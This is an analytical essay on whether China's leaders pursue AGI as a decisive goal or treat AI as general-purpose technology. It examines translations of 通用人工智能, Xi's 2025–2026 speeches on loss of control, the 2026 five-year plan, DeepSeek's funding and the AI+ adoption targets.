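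Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek's leaked remarks are better evidence of what Chinese laboratories believe, because he made them to investors in private. A transcript of the meeting, held in May, spread on Chinese social media in July 2026. 姚 (2026) reported in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋* that software had transcribed the recording without separating the speakers, and that the original audio was not publicly available. Feng (2026) noted in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek had not confirmed the document. But 李 and 温 (2026) reported for National Business Daily, in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, that an institution that invested in DeepSeek had told the newspaper the transcript was genuine. The transcript is also consistent with a 2024 interview in which Liang called AGI the company's destination.

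In the transcript, Liang treats products for consumers and businesses as by-products of the work on AGI. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) lists his steps in order: agents this year, then models that keep learning, then AI that improves itself and helps people build better AI, and finally embodied AI. Many of CSET's scientists consider embodied AI the way to reach AGI, but Liang puts it last, which fits poorly with Johnson's picture of laboratories and the state carrying out one plan. Liang is devoted to AGI but does not wish to keep it from others. He told the investors that if AI came to make up a tenth of the world economy, history would abandon anyone who tried to keep the gains for themselves.

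The state does have a financial link to DeepSeek. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the round included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. In November 2026, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, in the registration records. These investors evidently don't mind Liang's aim. But private firms such as Tencent also invested, and a stake in the country's best-known AI start-up is attractive for ordinary reasons. In June, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was leading the funding himself, which helped him keep control. If the state thought DeepSeek might build a decisive technology, it would have reason to want that control itself.

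### Whether anything could count against this view

Johnson's two pillars can accommodate almost any policy. Subsidies for factory robots count as adoption, and CSET would add that they are also a route to AGI. A giant training cluster would belong to the frontier pillar. Johnson's view could explain publishing models as a way to spread them, or restricting them as a way to protect China's control of the technology. This doesn't make Johnson wrong, but China's conduct can't do much to support his view if the opposite conduct would have fit it too.

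The view is easier to test as two claims. The more modest one is that the Chinese state deliberately funds research towards AGI while it promotes adoption. BIGAI and the Beijing measures are good evidence for this claim, which would become doubtful if such programmes lost their funding or turned into ordinary application projects. The claim also fits much of what Chan says, since a government can fund AGI research without racing.

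The bolder claim is that Beijing thinks AGI will be decisive. The two pillars should sometimes conflict, because a chip that is training a frontier model can't also run a hospital's chatbot. Leaders who thought AGI would be decisive, and not too far off, would usually favour the frontier when they had to choose. Johnson calls the pillars inseparable, and so avoids asking which one Beijing would put first. He does make one useful forecast, that Beijing will soon set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. A national target for model capability would be better evidence for his view than targets for agents, which would fit either view.

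The best case for thinking that Beijing is pursuing AGI as well as adoption is that its beliefs changed in 2026. In July, *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) described a government tightening its control over its most advanced technology. Chinese laboratories were also talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and Martin Chorzempa told Thompson in September that the subject had come up on some of their earnings calls. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), in November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Leaders who took that possibility seriously might well conclude that China must not be late in developing such AI.

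But *Qiushi* warned of danger to everyone, which is different from believing that the first country to build such a system would dominate the others, and some readers may take the warning as only the journal's own opinion. Chorzempa also says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work in alignment and security. That plan makes sense if coming second is good enough. *Trump on superintelligence* gives the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, and arguments about lasting dominance usually involve superintelligence. Thompson thought it was still unclear whether the Chinese government saw AI as central to geopolitical dominance in the way Washington does.

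## The view that Beijing has not settled the question

Chan and Johnson disagree about what China's leaders believe, but both assume that the leaders have made up their minds. Other analysts doubt this and describe leaders who want both growth and control from AI and keep changing the balance between them as the models improve. These analysts write mostly about regulation, so the claim that Beijing has no fixed belief about AGI is partly an inference from how it has handled other questions.

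### Development and security

Chinese officials usually describe their aims for AI as "development" and "security". Xi linked the two in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's new National Security Commission. In the published summary, *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), he calls development the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. His example is that a wealthy country can build a strong army, which then protects the country. He also extended national security to at least eleven fields, including culture, information and natural resources. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means "safety", so officials can use it when discussing a chatbot that criticises the Party, a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes human control.

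Development and security entered China's binding AI rules as a pair in July 2023, when the CAC published the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with the agreement of six other agencies. Article 3 commits the state to giving the two equal weight. This sounds like a warning to industry, but the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counts the article among three pro-business provisions that set the final version apart from the draft. The draft, published that April, would have required companies to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do.

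The rest of the Interim Measures are permissive in some respects and strict in others. They do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A service for that public must avoid a long list of forbidden content. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm. A laboratory could therefore supply a model to foreigners with no duties under these rules, but face close supervision if it offered the same model to the public at home as a chatbot.

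Officials and scholars can use the pairing of development and security to argue for almost anything. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the 2023 rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase common in Party circles. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce invoked the equal weight of development and security when it protested against an American order that stopped federal civilian agencies from using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Leaders with any belief about AGI could repeat the formula, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. An open release and a tight export limit in the same year need not show a change of mind, because officials can use the formula to justify both.

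### Four periods and two drivers

The formula doesn't determine how much weight each side gets at a given moment. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan (2025) try to explain this by how confident the leaders feel about Chinese AI and how well the economy is growing. In their account, leaders loosen their control over technology companies to get growth when they feel behind and the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

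| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy | Leading agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Low: China was catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules | MOST |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | High: Chinese firms led in facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Fines and investigations of technology firms; rules on algorithms and deepfakes | CAC |
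| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Low: ChatGPT had exposed a gap | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI; a general AI law postponed | CAC and NDRC |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | High: DeepSeek's R1 had reached the frontier | Weak; venture funding for AI start-ups fell by almost half in early 2025 | Faster adoption, with new labelling rules and limits on DeepSeek's staff | Not yet clear |

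The change in late 2022 best supports this view. ChatGPT appeared a month after Washington restricted chip exports, when nobody in China yet knew that stockpiles and weaker Nvidia chips would reduce the effect of the restrictions. Protests against the Covid lockdowns broke out in the same weeks. The NDRC's coordinating role dates from this period. Regulators put off a general AI law and kept writing narrow rules for particular uses, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. Such rules are easy to revise, which would suit a government that did not know where the technology was going, but they would also suit one that saw AI as a set of useful applications.

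By July 2025 the drivers had diverged, with confidence high but the economy weak. Singer and Sheehan say this had not happened since 2017 and conclude that Beijing's next moves would be harder to anticipate. They add that Beijing may impose more controls if the economy improves. This prediction is tentative, since they also allow that international tension or unrest at home could shift the balance.

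Their own history suggests a firmer answer. In the first period, growth was healthy but leaders thought China was behind, so the drivers already pointed in opposite directions, and policy was loose. If leaders' confidence mattered more than growth then, it might again, and DeepSeek's success would lead to tighter control even in a weak economy. This is only one case, and there was also less AI to regulate in 2017. Still, the travel approvals and draft export controls of 2026 fit this explanation better than the idea that the government is waiting for growth to recover.

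The drivers may also work differently than Singer and Sheehan describe. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and began to pay attention as the models neared the frontier. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reported a harsher tone about AI in a speech of July 8. In Lu's account, leaders tighten control because there is more to worry about, whereas in Singer and Sheehan's they do so because they think it is safe to. Both accounts predict stricter rules when models improve, so the events of 2026 can't show which is right.

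The other driver in the Carnegie paper is the economy, with a weak economy giving Beijing a reason to leave AI companies alone. But Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, describes a sharp rise over two years in fears that AI will displace workers, and these fears have apparently reached senior officials. If officials come to blame AI for lost jobs, a weak economy could become a reason to restrict AI companies.

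### Openness and risk

Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina, made a similar argument about open-weight models in August 2026. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that the government embraces open models but "has not yet decided precisely how it will strike a balance". He points out that Xi's July speech followed its line encouraging open source, which some observers had read as a commitment to keep publishing models whatever the risk, with a recommendation to keep AI secure and controllable. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, likewise read the line on open source as a restatement of existing policy and suspected, from a proverb about adapting to change, that Xi was leaving room to revise it.

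Webster expects officials to intervene only when risks that they cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the benefits of openness. They could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 and did not, so they evidently found those releases acceptable. That is weak evidence of whether they will allow the next model. They can also wait, because American laboratories are ahead and will probably encounter any new danger first.

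This is good evidence that Beijing is undecided about open models, but that is a narrower question than what it believes about AGI. Leaders could be certain that AI resembles electricity and still be unsure whether to publish a model that helps hackers. Webster doesn't claim that Beijing is undecided about AGI, and anyone who cites him for that has to explain why indecision about open models implies it.

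He also warns against treating the lack of a clampdown as a puzzle, since it is puzzling only to people who expected one. He compares them to the American scholars who kept asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer. The same warning applies to the view that Beijing is undecided about AGI. "Undecided" suggests that China's leaders are considering whether AGI is decisive, but they may never have asked that question in the way Washington does.

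*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), published four days before Webster's article, finds much less indecision. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. If so, openness and limits are parts of one strategy. But they acknowledge that legal scholars and state media are still discussing the system and that it has not reached legislation. Even if Beijing adopts it, officials will have to decide which models belong in each category, and Webster thinks that question is still open.

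### Divided agencies

China's conduct can also look undecided when every official involved knows what they want, because different agencies want different things. The NDRC and MIIT want growth, the CAC wants control over content, and the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, helps test models for cyber risks. The Foreign Ministry wants support from developing countries, and cheap open models help it get that support. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) warns that limits on foreign downloads would make Chinese models less attractive just as China was founding a World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries. Yet the Ministry of Commerce had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that Cheung and Wang cite. If each agency is just doing its job, any single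 belief that an observer infers from their combined conduct will be one that nobody holds.

There is some evidence of such rivalry. In 2024 China was considering an AI safety institute, partly to get into an international network of them, and Sheehan heard that several parts of the bureaucracy competed to run it. The result was an association of existing organisations, reportedly under the NDRC, and it isn't clear that the association has any power its members lacked. The CAC has also run the World Internet Conference since 2014, while the city of Shanghai runs the competing World AI Conference with help from the Foreign Ministry. Sheehan believes this competition affects which ministries engage with the Shanghai event. He also notes that officials cite Xi's words to advance their own aims, in regulatory fights and even in grant applications. Officials who favour either openness or control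 can therefore cite a speech that praises both.

The history of the 2023 rules fits this version better than it fits the two drivers. Singer and Sheehan date the looser period from late 2022, but in April 2023, when the economy was weak and China felt behind, the CAC was as strict as usual and issued a draft that was nearly impossible to comply with. The rules softened only after scholars and companies objected, and the NDRC was listed second among the signatories of the final text.

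Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that this picture is increasingly out of date. Local governments and firms had wide freedom while China could buy what it needed abroad, but since 2022 the central government has taken firmer control of technologies it considers strategic, including chips and AI. In July 2025 Xi publicly attacked local officials for reckless investment in strategic industries. Bartley concludes that the system is a hybrid, in which the central government directs work where security is at stake and allows looser competition elsewhere. Most of his evidence concerns the provinces, though, and central ministries may still disagree with one another.

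In July 2026, laboratory heads felt no pressure to close their models, even as the press reported planned limits. Asia Society offers three explanations: the laboratories had not heard of the plans, the government was divided, or the planned limits were narrower than a general move to closed models. Only the second supports the view that Beijing has not settled the question because its agencies disagree.

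### Whether the order of events fits

If Beijing adjusts as models improve, new limits should follow advances in the models, and several did. The first reported restrictions on DeepSeek's staff came in early 2025, after R1. The reported talks about the best models came in July 2026. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was rapidly closing the gap with the frontier at the time, and that analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent. The draft export controls followed in October, after Kimi K3.

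The pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia's chips doesn't fit. Digital Watch's *China pushes back on Nvidia chip sales, undercutting Trump’s proposed export deal* describes private notices about the H20 sent in the summer of 2025, around the time Washington agreed to license the sales. An American decision seems to have prompted them, rather than a new Chinese model. Officials could call the notices a security measure or a development measure, but nobody could have predicted them from the formula.

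The rest of the sequence is not strong evidence for indecision either. Leaders who saw AI as a general-purpose technology would also guard know-how more closely once China had more of it, and leaders who thought AI decisive certainly would. The view that Beijing is undecided is also weak because it fits so many outcomes that it predicts none of them strongly. The invented numbers below give the chance of each change in the rules on open models over one year.

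| Change in the rules | Undecided | Decisive and near | General-purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tighter | 33% | 80% | 20% |
| No change | 33% | 15% | 60% |
| Looser | 33% | 5% | 20% |

A year of tightening favours "decisive and near" over "undecided" by 2.4 to 1, and a year without change favours "general-purpose" over "undecided" by 1.8 to 1. Reversals favour "undecided". If each year is independent of the last, a tightening followed by a loosening has an 11% chance under "undecided" and a 4% chance under either of the other views. Beijing has made few real reversals on open models so far. The limits have mostly grown, and the releases have continued.

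This view would be less plausible if Beijing published a threshold for open release and officials kept to it when a stronger model crossed it, even though the developer, the Foreign Ministry and foreign users all wanted an exception. It would also be less plausible if every agency moved in the same direction for several years, even when this clearly hurt the agency's own aims. The separate claim that Beijing adjusts to the models could prove wrong if the rules tightened while Chinese models did not improve, or loosened just after a big advance.

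## What Chinese leaders and plans say about AGI

Much of the disagreement over whether Beijing wants AGI is about how to translate one term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two, *tongyong*, mean "general" or "for general use", and Chinese planners also use them to describe chips, software and quantum computers. The full term can therefore be translated as "artificial general intelligence", which refers to human-level machines, or as "general-purpose AI", which refers to systems like ChatGPT that can already do many different tasks.

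Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's forum on the new five-year plan, prefers to translate *tongyong* as "general-purpose", because the word describes how widely people can use a tool, whereas American definitions of AGI describe how humanlike a system's intelligence is. She is right about the word, but some Chinese institutions, such as BIGAI, use it to mean more than that. So its meaning in a given text depends on the context.

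### From a research list to the Politburo

The State Council's plan of July 2017 uses the term in a box of research topics. The first of the eight kinds of basic theory listed there ends with 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, translate this as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". Johnson translates *tongyong* (通用) as "general" instead of "common", giving "data-driven general artificial intelligence", followed by the mathematics. The first translation implies that the State Council wanted mathematics that would work for many kinds of AI, and the second that it wanted a mathematical basis for AGI. The grammar allows both, but the same box also uses *tongyong* for computing methods that many systems could share, which favours the first.

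Johnson takes the phrase as evidence that the Party's idea of the AI frontier "has always encompassed AGI models". The phrase is weak support for that claim because it is only part of one item in a list, and the plan's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 don't name AGI. The 2030 goal was for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan.

Another passage would have supported Johnson's argument better. The State Council also asked for systems combining people and machines in which "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels", as Creemers and colleagues translate it. The drafters were evidently willing to write about human-level ability, but they expected it from people and machines working together, and they didn't call it 通用人工智能.

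On April 28, 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called on officials to 重视通用人工智能发展, "attach importance to the development of" general AI or AGI, and to guard against risks, according to the official summary of its meeting. GovAI translated the term as "general artificial intelligence" and noted that no Politburo summary had promoted it before. The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) translated it as "artificial general intelligence", which would mean that China's most senior leaders had endorsed the pursuit of human-level AI. They may instead have meant general-purpose AI, in which case they were telling the country to catch up with ChatGPT.

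Irene and Westgarth, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, chose "AGI" and remarked that Chinese officials had embraced a term that Western politicians left to science fiction. They found earlier uses, including a 2019 article in the prosecutors' newspaper about who would be criminally responsible for the acts of "AGI robots". But officials may have used the term freely because it meant something less dramatic to them. The Politburo meeting was about the economy, and the sentence containing the term follows others on electric cars, charging stations and energy storage, which would be an odd place to announce a national effort to build machines as intelligent as people.

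State newspapers soon gave some idea of what the leaders meant. Economic Daily quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", according to GovAI. The definition doesn't mention human ability. An enthusiast in 2023 might have thought that ChatGPT already met most of it, although a tool can be versatile without autonomy or creativity. In June, an article on AI in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, listed four uses: office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting, the South China Morning Post reported. That summer Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, suggested that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*.

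Chan, in his High Capacity essay, found that the city of Beijing's measures to carry out the new policy likewise used "general AI" almost interchangeably with ordinary "AI". This is mostly right, but the city also wanted "new paths" to general AI, and GovAI noticed a call for research on "intent alignment", which means getting a system to do what people intend. Officials seem to have used the term for large models and whatever might come after them, without deciding how capable those successors would be.

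The call to guard against risks could also be read broadly or narrowly. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* presented it as public concern about AGI, "a more powerful version of current AI technologies". Yet the city's most concrete safety measure was a security assessment, like the one in the national rules, for models that could sway public opinion, which the Party would worry about even without AGI.

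### Xi's study session in April 2025

At Politburo study sessions, an expert briefs the leaders and Xi then gives instructions. The session on April 25, 2025 was the first on AI since 2018, and the expert was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University.

The headline of the official summary includes the phrase 突出应用导向. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) translates it as "prioritize practical application", and CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) as "Be Strongly Oriented Toward" applications. In both translations, the phrase clearly favours use over a race to the frontier. Xi's remarks on research, chips and industry don't contain the term 通用人工智能 (AGI), which is presumably why Johnson described the session as only a "tacit" endorsement of AGI.

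Johnson's case depends more on the phrase 占领先机、赢得优势, which means roughly "seize the initiative and win the advantage". In Xinhua's Chinese summary, Xi says this requires breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He then calls for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software and tells officials to face up to China's gaps. He was certainly talking about competition, but he could have said the same about other technologies, such as batteries.

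### Whether the new five-year plan makes AGI a goal

The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 is the most authoritative of these texts because ministries and local governments have to turn it into their own programmes. AI also has a much larger place in it than in the 2021 plan. Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six.

The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) mentions general AI in a passage on models and algorithms. It encourages work on agents, embodied AI and other technologies, and then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Translations of this phrase differ even within the DigiChina forum. Costigan translates it as "development pathways toward general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that planners "even 'explore'" developing artificial general intelligence. Euclera's English version reads "actively exploring pathways towards general AI",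 but nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "actively".

The next sentence in the plan calls for 通用大模型, general-purpose large models, to develop alongside models built for particular industries. *Tongyong* there plainly means "general-purpose", which supports Costigan. But the planners treat such models as something China already has and should improve, whereas they want someone to find a route to 通用人工智能. So that term probably means something beyond today's models in this plan, and "AGI" is a better translation here than it was in 2017 or 2023. The planners don't say that 通用人工智能 has to match people at nearly all mental work.

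A box on frontier science comes closer to AGI than this phrase, which Costigan thinks is as close as the plan gets. The box's entry on brain research ends with 构建类脑通用智能系统, "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", and "build" is a stronger verb than "explore". This fits the evidence from CSET that the state funds routes to AGI other than language models. But the goal of building this system comes after a list of work on brain diseases, and the box's separate entry on AI lists better chips, software, model designs and safety research without mentioning general intelligence.

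The plan therefore makes the search for AGI an official research task but does not make achieving AGI a national goal. Neither passage gives a deadline, a test of success or a responsible body. Planners were more exact about other things, such as building 500,000 base stations for faster mobile networks. They also promised "unconventional measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a list of fields that includes chips, machine tools, basic software and biomanufacturing. AI models are not on that list, although advances in chips and basic software would help developers build them.

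Costigan adds that the government's work report for 2026, the annual counterpart to the plan, does not mention AGI. She concludes that officials see AGI as worth pursuing over several years but not urgent. The omission is weak evidence by itself, since work reports deal mostly with the coming year, but it fits the plan's cautious wording.

Leaders who thought AGI was decisive and near would probably have used stronger wording in the plan. They might have kept quiet to avoid alarming Washington, but hiding their main priority would slow the effort, because officials across the country take their priorities from the plan. The wording is much less useful for distinguishing leaders who think AGI is decisive but distant from those who see AI as a technology like electricity, since either group could ask scientists to explore AGI.

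### Warnings about losing control

Chinese officials were worried about machines escaping control before the current models existed. A long State Council plan from 2017 called for international research on 机器人异化, literally "robot alienation", which seems to mean robots turning away from or against their makers. But the plan gave the topic only a few words near the end, and for years afterwards the leaders' public warnings were mostly about more ordinary risks.

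That changed in 2026. At a Politburo study session in January, Xi warned of a loss of control while discussing future technologies in general, according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's forum on the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In July he gave more attention to AI safety at a national science conference, and on July 16 *Qiushi* published an essay about keeping AI under human control. Xi opened the Shanghai conference the next day and spoke specifically of losing control of AI. Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when he had done so.

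In the speech, which Xinhua published in English as *Full text* (Xi 2026), Xi asks for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Near the end, after saying that AI is advancing "at a staggering speed", he asks governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asks how people can "get along with thinking machines". He never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

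*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), an official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps the line about human control but drops the one about losing that control. The ministry was probably just saving space, since the summary also drops Xi's opening comparison of AI with the steam engine, which is clearly not sensitive.

Arcesati distinguishes two Chinese words that are both translated as "control". The older one is 可控, "controllable", which Chinese officials use to mean political control, cybersecurity, or independence from foreign technology. The new five-year plan uses it in the last sense when it calls for 自主可控 hardware and software, meaning products that no foreign government can cut off. Treating every "controllable" in Chinese policy as a sign of worry about rogue AI would greatly overstate that worry.

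The newer word is 失控, "loss of control". Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems that misbehave, but she isn't sure that China's leaders worry about what Western safety researchers call misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) hints that they might. An inherent risk would come from the system itself, such as from a flaw in its design, and a secondary one from its effects on society. The *Qiushi* essay suggests a broader concern, because it treats control as people keeping their own judgement and power in a world full of AI, and they could lose both even if every AI system followed its orders.

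Xiaomeng Lu is more struck by how prominent the warning is. Leaders used to put safety near the end of their remarks or list it among other topics. Lu sees a subtle but meaningful change and leaves open whether it is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer reads the same passages as instructions to regulators. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

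Matt Sheehan suspects that Xi was leaving himself room to revise policy, which bears on this less directly. The proverb that prompted his suspicion comes just before the passage on losing control, and Xi follows it immediately with remarks on the speed of AI progress and the need to keep refining controls. On this reading, Xi was telling officials to expect new dangers and had no fixed one in mind.

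### Whether the fear implies a belief in powerful AI

A leader can fear losing control of AI without expecting AGI. The new five-year plan calls for AI to help run the power grid, robots to do dangerous jobs, and agents to be used throughout finance and logistics. A badly designed agent with today's abilities could do great damage in any of these areas. People can also lose control of systems that aren't intelligent, such as trains and chemical plants. Xi's warning does imply that he expects AI to act with some independence and to have serious consequences if it goes wrong.

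Leaders can also believe that AI will be very powerful without believing that it will be decisive, because a powerful system is useful to a country only if the country can direct it. Xi's words are consistent with two views about control. Leaders who thought nobody could control a superintelligent system would have less reason to think that the first country to build one would dominate the others, and more reason to want an agreement that nobody builds it. Leaders who thought the control problem was hard but solvable might draw the opposite conclusion and try to solve it first.

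Xi may not have meant these remarks, since a reputation for caution would help him recruit members for the new AI organisation in Shanghai. But he had also raised the subject in January and at the science conference, where his immediate listeners were Chinese officials and scientists, so it is less likely that he was only trying to impress foreigners.

The warnings grew stronger after July, at least in print. *Qiushi*'s November warning about an "intelligence explosion" was much closer to the Western debate about superintelligence than its July essay, though that may be because the two pieces had different writers. A statement agreed with Washington would carry more weight than a journal article, because China's leaders would have to accept its exact words and other governments could hold them to it. Lu thinks safety may be one of the few subjects where Chinese and American interests overlap,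 but the two countries' official dialogue on AI was still taking shape in July.

### Routine phrases and new ones

Much of the language that sounds most like a race is standard in Chinese planning. The new five-year plan, for example, uses "commanding heights" (制高点) to describe its aim for science and technology as a whole, and its chapter on AI uses the phrase for industrial applications, not AGI. Translation can hide this repetition, since Euclera translates the term as "a dominant position" in one place and "strategic advantages" in the other.

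| Phrase | Where it appears | How new it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Commanding heights" | 2017 plan; 2026 plan, for technology in general and for uses of AI | Routine |
| "Strategic technology" | 2017 plan; April 2025 session | Routine for AI since 2017 |
| "New whole-of-nation system" (新型举国体制), meaning national mobilisation of resources | April 2025 session; 2026 plan, for technology in general | Routine |
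| "Controllable" | 2017 plan; 2026 plan; July 2026 speech | Routine, with several meanings |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | April 2025 session; 2026 plan; July 2026 speech | Recent, but not new in July 2026 |
| 通用人工智能 | 2017 research list; 2023 Politburo summary; 2026 plan | An old term that has become more prominent |
| "Loss of control" | January 2026 session, for technology in general; July 2026 speech, for AI | New |

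Routine phrases reveal little about Beijing's views on AGI, and some of the safety language is also routine. Schaefer treats the call for monitoring and emergency response as a sign of coming regulation. She may be right, but Xi had asked for the same system 15 months earlier, according to CSIS's summary of the April 2025 session.

The two important changes are that 通用人工智能 moved from a research list to the main text of a five-year plan, and that Xi began to mention "loss of control" in his own speeches. Both suggest that the leaders take advanced AI more seriously than they did in 2017. Neither shows that they expect it soon or think it will belong to whoever builds it first.

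Xi's opening remarks in Shanghai are more direct evidence on that last point. He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, each of which, he said, changed how people live and work and brought a great leap in development. This is almost exactly the general-purpose view, although it is also a safe way to begin a speech to foreign guests. The comparison does not rule out a concern with power, since the countries that industrialised first used their lead to dominate those that came late, including China. Later in the speech, Xi warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI".

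## What the state pays for: the AI+ initiative and computing power

Spending is a useful check on what leaders say about AI, because money and chips used for one purpose can't be used for another. The state's main AI programme is AI+. Its founding text is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a published policy dated August 21, 2025 and addressed to every province and ministry.

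### What the AI+ document asks for

The programme covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants AI used in crop breeding, medical diagnosis, teaching, city management and bidding for public contracts, and wants it to provide emotional comfort and companionship.

The AI+ initiative aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also aims for AI to be a major source of economic growth by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society", in support of the Party's existing goal of basically achieving socialist modernisation.

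One short paragraph on developing models calls for basic research, several technical approaches, new model designs and more efficient training. Another, on computing power, calls for faster progress on "ultra-large-scale" clusters, which are large groups of chips that can work together on one task. A government racing to AGI would care about these clusters more than anything else in the document, but the State Council attached a number only to adoption, not to them. The document also has no budget.

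Johnson, by contrast, takes the emphasis on agents as a sign that Beijing sees frontier models as central, and concludes that the State Council in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. China will need good models to reach the 90% target, but it could do so without anyone building AGI. Simple agents already existed when the State Council set the target, and a shop's ordering assistant would presumably count towards it.

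The AI+ document's brief treatment of jobs is some evidence against Johnson's reading. In September 2025 Matt Sheehan called it the highest-level Chinese document he had seen that directly addressed unemployment from AI, yet it has only one sentence on the risk. If the State Council had expected machines to match people at nearly all mental work by 2035, it would probably have written more about what people would do instead, although it may have kept this short to avoid alarming them.

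The State Council didn't define the penetration rate. It could be the share of people who use a smart device or agent, the share of firms that do, or the share of new devices that contain AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* treats it as a share of people. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan says he asked several people, including some Chinese people with a background in law or policy, whether the rate covered the six fields or the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most said the text was unclear. He thinks the targets are nearly impossible to meet and "more gestural than actual".

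### How ministries and provinces carry it out

Vague targets can still have an effect. Sheehan describes AI+ as a "call-and-response" policy. The leadership announces that a technology is a priority, and officials across the country look for something to do about it because that helps their careers. Private investors then follow in the hope of subsidies.

Under the 2017 AI plan, a police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people in security footage, a university in Shandong opened a research centre for medical and marine AI, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. Sheehan thinks many such projects were wasteful but that the campaign as a whole sped up the industry.

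The NDRC coordinates AI+, and each ministry plans for its own sector. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued the first sector document, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy*, in September 2025. MIIT and seven other bodies followed in January 2026 with the plan for manufacturing, which, in CSET's translation, includes selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". The education ministry issued its *“AI + Education” Action Plan* in April. In September MIIT added a plan for the software industry, as Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reported. That plan's targets for 2028 include 100 flagship agents and AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software firms, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

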